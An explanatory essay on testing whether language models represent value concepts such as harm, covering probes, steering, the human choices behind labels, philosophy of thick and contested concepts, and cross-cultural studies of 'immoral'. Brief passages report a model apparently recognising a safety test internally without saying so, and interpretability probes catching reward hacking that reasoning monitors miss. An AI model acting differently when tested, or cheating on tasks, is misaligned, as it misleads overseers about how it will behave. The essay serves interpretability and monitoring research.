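# Whose concepts count when checking whether a model represents values correctly

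## How a model's values are checked from the inside

An internal value check tests a language model's values by examining the numbers inside the model as well as its answers. Developers train a language model on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to behave as they want, for instance to refuse requests that would hurt someone. They can check whether the further training worked by asking the model questions and grading its answers. In an internal check, researchers also search the model's internal numbers for a pattern that corresponds to a value concept, which is a concept people use to evaluate persons, acts or texts, such as harm, fairness or honesty. They can then track the pattern while the model runs and compare the texts it picks out with the texts people would pick out.

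Checking a model's values from the inside usually starts with examples that people have labeled harmful or harmless, or honest or dishonest. Not everyone would label them the same way, so a check for harm may measure how closely the model matches the people who labeled the examples. A different group might have produced a different check.

Developers look inside a model because its answers can mislead them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of whether Claude, the company's model, would take destructive actions while writing code. In 16% of cases, a tool that turns the model's internal numbers into text produced text suggesting that Claude had recognised the test, though Claude never wrote this itself. On real conversations the figure was below 1%. If a model behaves well partly because it has recognised a test, its good answers are weak evidence about what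 it will do elsewhere. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey adds in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only outputs may catch less.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which in a large model contains thousands of numbers. A list of two numbers gives the position of a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of thousands gives the position of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two activations can therefore be near or far apart, and there can be a direction from one group of activations to another.

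A value direction is a direction along which texts on opposite sides of a value concept separate. The usual recipe for finding one is short. Take the activations of the positive examples and average them, do the same for the negative examples, and subtract:

v = m₊ − m₋

Here m₊ and m₋ are the two averages and v is the direction. "Positive" only marks the side that should score high, so in a check for harm the harmful texts are the positive ones. The score of a new text with activation a is the dot product v · a, found by multiplying each number in v by the matching number in a and adding up the products. A text with a high score lies far along the direction.

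Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, used a version of this method for seven value concepts, including fairness, truthfulness and harmfulness. They gave a model pairs of opposed texts, such as a request for a breakfast tutorial and a request for a bomb-making tutorial, and took the activation at the last token of each. They then averaged the differences within the pairs, which gives the same result as subtracting the two averages. Because how well a concept separates can vary by layer, they repeated this at every layer and found that the middle layers worked best.

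Adding a threshold to a direction turns it into a probe, a simple classifier that uses an activation to predict the label people gave the text. Taking the difference of means is one of the simplest ways to build a probe. Other methods adjust the probe's weights step by step to minimize its mistakes on the labelled examples, but they also require both activations and labels. Scoring a token takes only one dot product, so a company can run many probes over a great deal of text.

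### A worked example with two communities

Suppose that a model's activations have only two numbers. Community A collects texts and labels them harmful or harmless. The harmful texts have an average activation of (3, 1), and the harmless texts have an average of (1, 0). The probe's direction is the difference between these averages, (3, 1) − (1, 0) = (2, 1). Its threshold is the score of the point halfway between them, (2, 0.5), which is 2 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.5. A new text with the activation (2, 2) scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 6, which is above 4.5, so the probe flags it as harmful.

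Community B builds a probe for the same model in the same way, from examples its own members chose and sorted. Its harmful texts average (2, 4) and its harmless texts (1, 1). The direction is (1, 3), and the halfway point, (1.5, 2.5), scores 1.5 + 7.5 = 9. The text at (2, 2) scores 2 + 6 = 8, which is below 9, so it passes.

Both communities did the arithmetic correctly on the same activation, but their probes disagree because their example texts have different averages. With the halfway threshold, each probe labels a new text according to which average is nearer, and (2, 2) is nearer to the average of A's harmful texts but also nearer to the average of B's harmless ones. The probes also weight the two numbers differently. A's gives the first number twice the weight of the second, while B's gives the second three times the weight of the first. If the first number rose with talk of physical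 injury and the second with insults to a family, A's probe would respond mostly to injury and B's mostly to insult, though both communities would call the result "harm".

Researchers often compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For A and B it is about 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. So two value directions can be fairly similar and still lead to opposite classifications of a text near the boundary.

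The communities in this example differ in both their texts and their labels, but different labels alone are enough to produce different directions. Take four texts at (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4). One group calls the second and fourth harmful, so its direction is (4, 0). Another group calls the third and fourth harmful, so its direction is (0, 4). The groups agree on half of the texts, yet their directions are at right angles. In both cases the halfway point is (2, 2), which scores 8. A fifth text at (3, 1) scores 12 with the first group's direction, above the halfway score, and 4 with the second's, below it.

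### Steering

A probe can detect information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. To test whether a direction affects the model's behaviour, researchers add it to the activations while the model runs and see how the output changes. This is called steering. In the example above, adding A's direction (2, 1) to the text at (2, 2) moves it to (4, 3) and raises its score from 6 to 11. If the model then refuses a request that it would otherwise have answered, the direction has some influence on refusals.

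*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that is easy to follow because it doesn't involve values. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The activation at the line break appeared to contain a plan to end the next line on "rabbit". The researchers constructed a direction leading from "rabbit" to "mouse" and added it at that point only. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd.

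Steering is good evidence about cause and effect inside the model, but it doesn't help choose between community A's concept and community B's. Steering along either community's direction might change the model's refusals, since the two directions overlap and each may also overlap with whatever the model uses.

*Interpreting Social Respect* (Hutchinson, Pittl and Mitchell, 2019) applied a related method to value words. The Google researchers studied two versions of a model that scores online comments for toxicity. They used concept activation vectors, an earlier name for directions learned from sets of examples, to relate the model's internal numbers to concepts such as "respectful" and "abusive". They moved a comment's internal representation along a concept's direction and recorded whether the predicted toxicity rose. In the older version, it tended to rise for comments that mentioned LGBT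 identities, whether human raters had judged them toxic or neutral, which suggests that the identity words themselves pushed the score up. The later version, which its developers had adjusted to reduce bias, treated the toxic and neutral comments very differently.

The examples of respect in that study came from a Google project that collected them at events including Sydney Mardi Gras and San Francisco Pride. People entered the identity terms they used for themselves and wrote positive statements with them. Hutchinson and colleagues called their approach normative because they added data to define the values they believed ought to hold, whereas a descriptive approach would have used the patterns already on the internet. Statements gathered elsewhere would have tested the same model against a different idea of respect.

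### Features that nobody labelled

If labels reflect the labellers' concepts, an obvious remedy is to use a method that needs no labels, such as a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it also learns. Nobody specifies in advance what these directions, which researchers call features, should represent. A large dictionary may contain features that respond to insults, legal language or programming errors.

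However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the dictionary can have gaps that are hard to predict, and that a person or another model has to name each feature by studying the texts that activate it most and deciding what they have in common. Suppose the top texts for one feature describe a son shouting at his father, a stranger cursing in a temple and a vandal at a grave. One reader would name the feature "disrespect", another "harm" and a third "sacrilege". A developer looking for harm features would find it only if it had been named "harm".

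Sparse autoencoders may be unnecessary. Researchers introduced them because single neurons, the individual numbers in the network, seemed to respond to many unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues as a working hypothesis that the field misread this evidence and that people can understand most neurons directly. If that is right, researchers can drop the autoencoders, but they will still have to put the neurons' roles into words. In a short reply to this line of work, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) stresses how much such conclusions depend on the prompts and documents that researchers run through the model. A team that runs only English text will name its features after what English speakers write about.

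Natural language autoencoders, the method behind the "rabbit" experiment, use a model to name what an activation represents. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and another copy turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for a close reconstruction, but it doesn't require the words to mean what a reader takes them to mean. The descriptions stay readable largely because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on text summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. The word "harmful" in a description therefore probably means something close to what it means when Claude Opus 4.5 uses it, and that model is itself the product of much human writing and labelling. The descriptions can also be plainly false, such as when they mention phrases that aren't in the text. Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for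 recurring themes and look for independent confirmation.

### Where human judgement enters

People make at least five decisions when they check a model's values from the inside. One is which concept to test, which also means choosing a word for it in some language. Xu and colleagues chose seven concepts and tested them in sixteen languages, but they took their examples from English datasets, including three parts of ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements. They translated these examples into the other fifteen languages with Google Translate. They acknowledge that cultures may interpret the same value differently and leave that question for later research.

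Someone also writes or selects the examples. Nearly everyone would sort breakfast and bombs the same way. Such clear pairs help in finding a direction, but they don't settle where that direction will place a text about corporal punishment or a joke about religion. Two communities could agree on every training pair and still disagree about most of the cases a developer wants the check for.

Annotators, either people or models standing in for them, then label the examples, and the four-text case above shows how much two labels can affect the result. After that, someone has to interpret the direction. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a recent example. Reward hacking is when a model cheats to score well on a task. Goodfire found a direction for it by taking the difference of means over simple, artificial code examples. To check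 what the direction represented, its researchers looked at the internet texts that activated it most. One was about computers that manufacturers had designed to look fast in speed tests. The researchers took such texts as evidence of a concept of cheating, which is reasonable, but it is still an interpretation, and "cheating" is an evaluative term.

The last decision is where to set the threshold, and the halfway point is a convention. If Community A had set its threshold at 6.5 instead of 4.5, the text at (2, 2) would have passed with no change in the direction or in any label. A company will set the threshold low if it fears missing harmful texts and high if it fears false alarms. Some published tests don't need a threshold. Xu and colleagues, for example, count a success whenever the positive text of a pair scores higher than the negative one. Their accuracy figures therefore measure how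 often a direction puts two texts in the expected order, but not where harm begins.

These decisions matter more now that such tools are used outside research. Goodfire reports that its probes catch cheating that monitors of written reasoning miss, and proposes using them during training runs. In May 2026 Anthropic still considered natural language autoencoders too expensive for large-scale monitoring. By December, according to Lindsey, tools that translate activations into text were becoming the basis for monitors that the company runs in production, though the team did not yet trust them enough to make them its main defence. The British government's AI Security Institute similarly warns in *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Most of this work concerns misconduct such as cheating or concealment. A monitor for harm or disrespect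 would face the same technical difficulties, and the people it serves might also disagree about what it should catch.

### Whose word, whose labels, whose authority

When someone reports that a model represents harm correctly, it helps to ask three things separately.

The English word "harm" may cover more or less than the nearest word in another language. Even two speakers of the same language may use a value word in different senses, especially a word such as "cruel", which both describes and condemns. If two people mean different things by "harmful", their probes measure different things, and a low cosine similarity between them doesn't show that either probe is faulty.

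A probe trained on human labels depends on who did the labeling, because people who share a word can still apply it differently if they have had different experiences or notice different details. *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops* (2026) reports ratings of respect, with reasons, for body-camera footage from Los Angeles. The same footage was rated by residents with ties to the police, residents affected by the justice system and residents with neither connection. Training a separate probe on each group's ratings would preserve any difference between the groups, which would be lost in a single direction trained on the average of all the ratings.

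Even if researchers know exactly what each community means and have recorded every label faithfully, a model that serves both communities still has to either flag the text at (2, 2) or pass it. Better probes cannot settle which it should do, because both probes may already accurately reflect how their communities label text. Someone has to give a reason why one community's standard should apply, or why the model should use different standards in different places, and that reason has to come from outside the activations.

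## When two people who use the same value word share a concept

Communities A and B both used the word "harm" for what their probes detected, and the probes disagreed about the text at (2, 2). The communities may share one concept of harm and hold different opinions about the text, or they may use one word for two concepts. If they share a concept, it makes sense to ask who is right, and facts or arguments may settle the disagreement. If they have two concepts, the developer needs two names for what the probes detect.

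### Extension, concept and conception

The extension of a concept is the set of cases it applies to. The extension of "cruel" contains every cruel act, including ones nobody has yet committed or described. A labelled dataset covers only a sample of cases, and its labels record which of them the annotators believe are in the extension, though the annotators may be wrong.

Two different concepts can have the same extension. In a stock example, philosophers suppose that every creature with a heart also has kidneys. Annotators who sorted animals by "has a heart" and then by "has kidneys" would produce identical labels, and probes trained on those labels would be identical too. Having a heart still isn't the same as having kidneys, and the labels would differ for a creature with only one of the two.

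A conception is an account of what falls under a concept and why. Rawls made the distinction between concepts and conceptions familiar in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People can share the concept of justice, roughly a proper balance between competing claims, while holding rival principles about which balance is proper. Without this distinction, every difference in labels would count as a difference in meaning, and people could not be mistaken about what is cruel or have a real disagreement about it.

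### Four ways two annotators can differ

Suppose a man writes in a family group chat that his adult son has shamed them all. Mara labels the message harmful and Idris labels it harmless.

Idris and Mara may disagree about the facts. Idris thinks the son has burned the dinner and the father is teasing him, while Mara thinks the son has just announced a divorce. If someone shows them the earlier messages, one of them will change the label.

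Two people who use the same value word may have different thresholds. Mara and Idris would both put a set of messages in the same order from mild to severe, but Mara calls messages harmful at a lower severity. Suppose four texts have activations at (0, 0), (4, 0), (6, 0) and (8, 0). Idris labels the last two harmful, so the harmful average is (7, 0) and the harmless average is (2, 0), which gives a direction of (5, 0) and a halfway point of (4.5, 0). Mara labels the last three harmful, so her averages are (6, 0) and (0, 0), which gives a direction of (6, 0) and a halfway point of (3, 0). The two directions point the same way, but the cut-offs differ, so the text at (4, 0) is the only one classified differently.

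Mara and Idris may have different conceptions of harm. Both think that harm leaves somebody worse off, but Mara counts the loss of a person's standing in the family, while Idris counts only injury, fear and material loss. They would still label some cases differently if they agreed on all the facts, but they could argue about the difference. Idris can say that losing standing matters only because of its consequences, and Mara can answer with a case in which someone loses standing without any further consequences.

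Mara and Idris may instead have different concepts. Suppose Mara learned from her instructions to use "harmful" for anything that breaks the chat service's rules, one of which forbids airing family quarrels. Once Idris discovers this, their dispute ends, because he can agree that the message breaks the rules and she can agree that it leaves nobody worse off. The English word "immoral" and its nearest Chinese equivalent may differ in roughly this way.

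A probe is trained only on the labels, so it can't show why two groups labeled texts differently. In the earlier four-text case, the two groups whose directions were at right angles could have had different concepts or different conceptions of the same concept, or one group could have misread two texts. Real annotators also get tired and make mistakes.

### Thin and thick concepts

Some value words leave more room for rival conceptions than others. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985 for concepts that both describe and evaluate, such as cruel, courageous and selfish. Thin concepts, such as good, bad, right and wrong, evaluate but describe little or nothing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains, an act can be bad in any number of ways, but a selfish act must involve putting oneself ahead of others to some degree.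 Two people can call very different acts wrong and still appear to mean the same thing, but someone who called people selfish for giving away all they owned would appear not to know the word.

The descriptive part also ties many thick concepts to particular places and times. Two societies may understand courage so differently that they have two concepts of it, and "lewd" has a use only within a certain kind of sexual morality. This causes trouble for annotators who reject that morality. People who object to the word "chaste" are reluctant to say that a woman is chaste, to say that she isn't, or even to ask. If a labelling form offers only "chaste" and "not chaste", such an annotator has to pick one, and the training data then contain a judgement that the annotator never made.

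### Whether a thick concept comes apart

Separabilists hold that a thick concept consists of a description and an evaluation, which analysis can in principle separate. Inseparabilists deny this. In *Shapelessness and the Thick*, Roberts (2011) uses tact to illustrate the simplest separabilist analysis, on which an act is tactful if and only if it has some descriptive property T and is good because it has T. If that were right, a company could describe T in its labelling instructions, and annotators could identify tactful messages without caring about tact or understanding why anyone does.

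The best-known argument against this comes from a 1981 paper by John McDowell. Roberts, though, thinks McDowell was writing about evaluation in general and that later philosophers turned his remarks into an argument about thick concepts. The argument has two premises.

1. If a value concept splits into an evaluation and a description with the same extension, then a person could learn to pick out exactly the right cases from the description alone, without understanding the evaluation.
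2. Nobody could do that.

The concept therefore doesn't split in this way. In support of the second premise, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* (2016) gives the example of an outsider who doesn't understand the sexual customs behind "chaste" and has to predict how insiders will apply the word to new cases. Williams thought an anthropologist could make these predictions without sharing the insiders' values, but only by imagining what it is like to hold them.

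Shapelessness would explain why the outsider fails. A concept is shapeless if no purely descriptive pattern unites the cases that fall under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* lists Margaret Little's examples of cruelty: kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party. It is hard to say what these have in common, and why a painful spinal tap isn't cruel, without using the idea of cruelty. Tact is similar. Roberts notes that it can be tactful to slip out of a conversation unnoticed, but also to interrupt rudely if that saves the speaker from a blunder.

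Cruelty can be shapeless and still depend on the descriptive facts. Most philosophers accept that if one of two acts is cruel and the other isn't, the acts must also differ in some descriptive respect. McDowell argues that a difference within each such pair doesn't guarantee a single descriptive respect in which all cruel acts are alike. He doesn't prove that there is none, and Roberts finds no decisive argument on either side.

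Separabilists usually reply by rejecting the first premise. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka argue that a concept can be separated into descriptive and evaluative parts even when the descriptive part is too general to determine what the concept applies to. On their analysis, calling a distribution "just" means saying that it is good and that it has certain unspecified properties that make any distribution with them good. An outsider who knows only that the word applies to distributions can't tell which ones are just without also knowing what makes a distribution good, or at least what the insiders think makes it good. Roberts, who aims to work out what inseparabilists are committed to, agrees that the argument defeats only the simplest separabilist analysis. She even constructs one that accepts shapelessness. To distinguish their view from this analysis, inseparabilists have to add that calling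 an act tactful is already an evaluation, and not a way of calling the act good.

Another reply is that shapelessness may have little to do with value. The word "pain" seems descriptive, but it may be impossible to say what all pains in all sentient creatures have in common without using the concept of pain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

### What a good probe would show

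Suppose a linear probe for cruelty sorts 95 of 100 new texts as the annotators did. Shapelessness could still be true even though the probe has found a pattern, because an activation isn't a description in McDowell's sense. The model learned from text in which people constantly call things cruel and explain why, so its activations may already encode the evaluation, and the probe may be detecting that. An inseparabilist can therefore expect the probe to do well. So can Elstein and Hurka, who would add that it has detected which features some group of writers treats as bad. A defender of the simplest analysis can say that it has found the descriptive property, so the score doesn't favour any of the three views.

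Success on the training texts shows even less. A linear probe can separate n activations under any labelling if the space has at least n − 1 dimensions and the activations don't happen to line up in some special way. With 1,000 training texts and 4,000 numbers in each activation, it could reproduce labels assigned by coin toss.

Training the probe on one kind of cruelty and testing it on others would be more informative. If its cruel examples all described beatings, it might have learned to detect the infliction of pain, and would then label the spinal tap cruel but not the missing invitation. If it classified both correctly, that would be good evidence that the model groups very different cruel acts together, but it wouldn't show whether the model groups them by a description or by an evaluation. A failure wouldn't establish shapelessness either, because the probe might have missed a pattern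 that was there.

The dispute still matters to anyone building a check. If the simplest analysis is right, developers can hope to find a neutral description of cruelty and let each community add its own attitude. On the other views, a probe that tracks how one community applies "cruel" to new kinds of cases also tracks that community's evaluations.

### Essentially contested concepts

People argue about some concepts for centuries without either side misusing the word. In a 1956 paper, W. B. Gallie called such concepts essentially contested and gave art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life as examples. Each describes a valued achievement with several parts, which people can weigh differently and may have to reconsider as circumstances change. Each party knows that others dispute its use of the word and defends that use against theirs. According to Gallie, they are having one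 argument rather than several because they all accept the authority of an original exemplar, and because their rivalry plausibly helps to keep its achievement alive or develop it further. On this account, two annotators who weigh elections and free speech differently could share the concept of democracy as long as both accept the authority of the same democratic tradition.

Pekka Väyrynen criticised this idea in a 2014 paper. He argued that we learn nothing special about evaluative concepts from this sort of contestability, because descriptive words with several dimensions can give rise to the same kind of dispute. For example, how painful a procedure is depends on both how intense the pain is and how long it lasts, and there may be more than one acceptable way to combine them. Two nurses could argue over whether a brief sharp pain or a long dull one is more painful without evaluating anything.

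If Väyrynen is right, a long-running dispute over "harmful" is not evidence that evaluation is part of the word's meaning. Such a dispute is also weak evidence that the parties share a concept. Gallie relied on an exemplar to ensure that they do, but it is hard to say what the exemplar would be for a word like "harm".

### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment to show how different two communities can be and still disagree. It builds on an earlier one by Hilary Putnam, who imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that a different chemical, XYZ, fills its lakes and taps. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water". If an Earthling says that a glass of H₂O contains water and a visitor from Twin Earth says that it doesn't, Putnam's view implies that they are talking past each other, since each uses the word for the liquid on their own planet.

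Richard Boyd proposed a similar account of moral words. Very roughly, "right" refers to whatever natural property causally regulates how people use the word. Horgan and Timmons replied with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. In McPherson's version, in *Semantic Challenges to Normative Realism*, people's use of their main moral word on Earth tracks the maximising of happiness. On Moral Twin Earth, it tracks the same thing within absolute limits, such as a ban on breaking promises. The two peoples otherwise use the word alike, to decide what to do and to criticise one another. When a broken promise increases happiness, an Earthling calls it right and a Twin Earthling says it isn't. On Boyd's account both speak truly, about different properties, as in the case of water. Horgan and Timmons think the two speakers obviously disagree.

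The argument against Boyd's account is that real disagreement requires a shared concept, and people who share a moral concept use it to refer to the same property. On his account the two peoples refer to different properties, so the account must be wrong.

Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, tell a version with Martians. They add that if the two species met and learned each other's languages, they would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morals. They also think that humans already differ in this way. Putnam described a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick, who held that all government spending on welfare, including public schools, was morally impermissible. Putnam thought this badly wrong. Both men had thought the matter through, and more reflection seemed unlikely to lead them to agree. It would be strange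 to conclude that they merely meant different things by "impermissible".

Some critics deny that disagreement requires a shared concept. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) argue that people who mean different things by a word can still disagree about how best to use it, often without saying so. They call this metalinguistic negotiation. When one person says that waterboarding is torture and another denies it, the two may be using different definitions, but the choice of definition affects how a state treats its prisoners. Such a negotiation requires both sides to agree roughly on what the word is for, and people who define torture differently may not agree about that either. Marques objects in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values.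 Ordinary usage gives the critics some support, though, since the studies in *It's common sense you don't need to believe to disagree* indicate that most people don't restrict the word "disagreement" to conflicts of belief.

David Merli doubts the intuition. Suppose the people on both planets had finished their moral inquiries and could answer every objection from the other side. Neither side could persuade the other, and it would no longer be obvious that they were talking about the same subject. McPherson points out that inquiry might have ended on one planet because of effective propaganda, in which case the two peoples could still share a concept.

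The contrast with water is also less secure than it looks. In four studies, Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2017, *Water is and is not H2O*) found that people didn't share the standard philosophical judgement. Participants had two criteria for what counts as water, one based on surface features and the other on deeper causal properties, so even a single speaker may apply a word by two standards.

Other philosophers accept the intuition and look for a better theory of what moral words refer to. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord argues in *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) that moral words refer to kinds that matter normatively, and that moral theory has to discover these kinds as chemistry discovered the nature of water. The two peoples could then be inquiring into the same thing, and at least one of them would be wrong. McPherson worries that moral inquiry, if that means what moral philosophers now do, could itself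 track different properties in different places. Ralph Wedgwood starts from the role of "ought" in reasoning, where believing that you ought to do something commits you to intending to do it. On his view, the Twin Earthlings' word expresses our concept if it has that role, and otherwise the disagreement is only verbal.

None of these replies justifies inferring different concepts from different labels, because people whose use of "right" tracks different properties may still share a concept and disagree about what falls under it. A lively dispute doesn't prove that the parties share a concept either, as Plunkett and Sundell argue.

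Agreement about when a word applies is also weaker evidence of a shared concept than it seems. McPherson describes a variant in which the Twin Earthlings have two words. They use one as we use "right", to decide and to criticise, but it tracks a different property. The other tracks the same property as our word, but they never use it to guide or judge anyone. The first seems the better translation of "right", although the second would score higher on a test set. Ordinary test sets provide even weaker evidence, because they cover only a small part of a word's extension. If one annotator means "causes physical pain" by "cruel" and another means "shows contempt for someone's suffering", they could agree on a thousand texts about beatings and birthday parties but disagree about whether a spinal tap is cruel.

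### Further cases, corrections and reasons

To find out whether two people share a concept, ask which further cases, corrections and reasons each of them would accept.

The further cases should differ from the original in one respect at a time. Mara can label the same message as if it were sent privately to the son, and then as if it were posted on a service whose rules allow family quarrels. If her label changes with the audience, she probably cares about the son's standing. If it changes with the rules, she was labelling rule-breaking. Asking both annotators to rank a dozen messages by severity will show whether they differ only in their threshold.

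The corrections Idris and Mara accept show what each of them counts as a mistake. Idris may change his label when he learns about the divorce, or when someone points out that he called a very similar message harmful last week. If Mara accepts the same sorts of correction, that is evidence that they are judging the same thing. If she would only change a label because it conflicted with the service's rulebook, she and Idris are probably applying two different concepts.

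Two annotators are more likely to share a concept if each treats the other's reasons as relevant, even when unpersuaded by them. If Idris agrees that public shame counts, but not that it counts enough, that suggests the two have one concept and two conceptions of it. If he can't see what shame has to do with the question, the annotators should try stating their views without the word "harmful". If each then accepts everything the other says, they were using the word for two different concepts. If they still disagree about whether the message should get through, they have a real dispute, though possibly about what to do rather than about what harm is.

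Some pairs will remain hard to classify, such as two people who both use a word to guide action but give no weight to each other's reasons. Merli disagrees with Horgan and Timmons about this case. Researchers can run the same altered messages through two probes and see whether the scores move together, but they can't get reasons or responses to correction from a probe. They have to get these from the annotators, as the researchers on the Los Angeles traffic stops did. Most of this test can't be done with a dataset that contains only labels.

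## Immorality and harm in English, Chinese and Mongolian

Evidence from China and Mongolia suggests that developers would often fail if they tried to check a model's concept of immorality by checking its concept of harm, at least for the words that dictionaries give as translations of "immoral". English speakers who list immoral acts usually mention killing and stealing, which cause obvious harm. The check could work fairly well in any language if harm is at the centre of morality everywhere, as some psychologists think. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) argue that people understand every moral transgression as one agent making another suffer, even when the act seems to have no victim, such as a breach of a purity rule.

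### Examples from five cities

In *Immorality East and West*, Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015) tested the assumption in three studies. In the first, 609 university students in Vancouver, Melbourne, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing completed a sentence that began "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…". The Canadians and Australians wrote in English and the others in Chinese. Research assistants sorted the 1,259 examples into 46 categories.

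Killing made up 8% of the examples from Vancouver and 4% of those from Melbourne, but the Chinese participants almost never mentioned it. Spitting on the street made up 7% of the examples from Shanghai, where only littering was more common, but Western participants rarely mentioned it. Beijing's most frequent examples included adultery, betraying others and being unfilial (failing in one's duties to one's parents). Stealing and lying were among the most common categories in all five cities.

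The simplest explanation would be a bad translation, so the researchers checked theirs. The Chinese materials used "bu daode" and a close variant of it. Of 16 bilingual students who translated "immoral" themselves, 15 wrote "bu daode" and one wrote a variant. Another 31 chose between "bu daode" and a word closer to "evil", and all chose "bu daode". Dictionaries and official usage support the same translation. So the correct translation of a word can still apply to different things than the original does.

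The Hong Kong participants answered the same Chinese question as those in Shanghai and Beijing, but their examples were more like the Western ones. Across the 46 categories, Hong Kong's frequencies correlated at 0.58 with Melbourne's and 0.40 with Vancouver's, where 1 is a perfect match in relative frequency and 0 is no relation. The correlations with Beijing (0.22) and Shanghai (0.15) were too weak to distinguish from zero. The researchers attribute the difference to Hong Kong's mixed heritage, especially in moral education. Sharing a written language or a country therefore doesn't guarantee sharing a standard for value words. Even Beijing and Shanghai correlated at only 0.46, compared with 0.89 for Vancouver and Melbourne.

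### Sorting the same 26 acts

People may leave killing off a list only because it doesn't come to mind. So in the second study, 480 students in Canada, Australia, Hong Kong and Beijing all judged the same 26 acts, taken from the most common categories in the first study. They rated each act "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "not wrong at all". For some of the acts, the table gives the percentage who chose "immoral", with the Canadians and Australians combined.

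| Act | Western | Hong Kong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a person | 81 | 75 | 42 |
| Stealing | 83 | 72 | 56 |
| Cheating on one's spouse | 83 | 92 | 79 |
| Casual sex with many people | 17 | 76 | 64 |
| Disrespecting one's parents | 30 | 59 | 74 |
| Littering | 20 | 35 | 67 |
| Spitting on the street | 11 | 42 | 70 |

The other 58% of the Beijing students all called killing wrong. Buchtel and colleagues suggest that these students may regard killing as a matter for the law and too extreme for a moral word. In Confucian ethics, people develop good character through courteous, fitting conduct in everyday life, and Chinese tradition has largely left serious crime to the criminal law.

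If a developer turned these percentages into labels by majority vote, the Western and Beijing labels would match on 16 of the 26 acts, including theft, bribery, adultery and betraying a friend. Eight acts, including spitting and gossip, would be labeled immoral only for the Beijing students. Killing and lying about important things would be labeled immoral only for the Westerners, though the two groups differed little over lying. A probe trained on the Beijing labels would learn to classify killing as "not immoral", even though 42% of the Beijing students called it immoral and none thought it acceptable.

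Hong Kong's majority labels would differ from the Western ones on four acts and from Beijing's on eight. On average, however, Hong Kong's percentages were 14 points from the Western ones and 15 from Beijing's.

### Harmfulness and incivility

Chinese participants might call spitting immoral because they think it harms society as a whole. To test this, Buchtel and colleagues ran a third study with American and mainland Chinese adults recruited online, and students in Beijing. The paper reports 443 participants, although its statistical tests imply about 461. Participants sorted the 26 acts as before and rated each one for harmfulness and incivility on six-point scales.

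The researchers averaged each participant's harmfulness and incivility ratings for the acts that person called immoral, then subtracted the averages for the acts the person called merely wrong. Among the Americans, the gap was 1.65 points for harmfulness and 0.69 for incivility. Among the Chinese, it was 0.36 and 0.84. Both groups therefore saw immoral acts as more harmful and more uncivilized than other wrong acts, but the gap was larger for harmfulness among the Americans and for incivility among the Chinese.

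A comparison across acts gave a similar result. The more harmful Americans thought an act was, the more of them called it immoral, with a correlation of 0.92. Among the Chinese, that correlation was only 0.27, while incivility and immorality correlated at 0.83. The two groups' harmfulness ratings correlated at 0.80, so they largely agreed about which acts are harmful and differed mainly over which acts to call immoral.

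Labels for "harmful" may carry over between these groups better than labels for "immoral", which is encouraging for a developer who wants to check for harm. But a correlation stays the same if one group rates every act a point higher, so the groups could still disagree about how bad an act must be before it counts as harmful.

The incivility ratings are harder to interpret. American and Chinese ratings correlated at only 0.14. Americans tended to rate the same acts as harmful and uncivilized (a correlation of 0.80), while the Chinese did not (0.15). "Uncivilized" and its Chinese counterpart thus seem to apply to different acts too, and anyone who says in English that Chinese morality is about incivility may be repeating the original translation problem.

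### Looking for a better Chinese word

In English, "immoral" contrasts with "ill-mannered". Psychologists who follow Elliot Turiel similarly distinguish moral rules, which hold whatever any authority says, from conventional rules, which an authority could change. Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018), in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, looked for this contrast in the United States, mainland China and Lithuania. In each country, they asked one group to list immoral acts and another to list uncultured ones. The Chinese words were "bu daode" for immoral and "bu wenming" for uncultured.

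Of the 60 Americans who listed immoral acts, 49 mentioned killing, compared with one of the 57 Chinese participants. The most frequent Chinese examples were being loud in public (49%), littering (47%) and spitting (42%). Seven of the ten most common "bu daode" (immoral) acts, including the top three, were also among the top ten "bu wenming" (uncultured) acts. The American lists of immoral and uncultured acts shared only stealing, and the uncultured acts included swearing, farting and nose-picking. The Lithuanian lists shared three acts.

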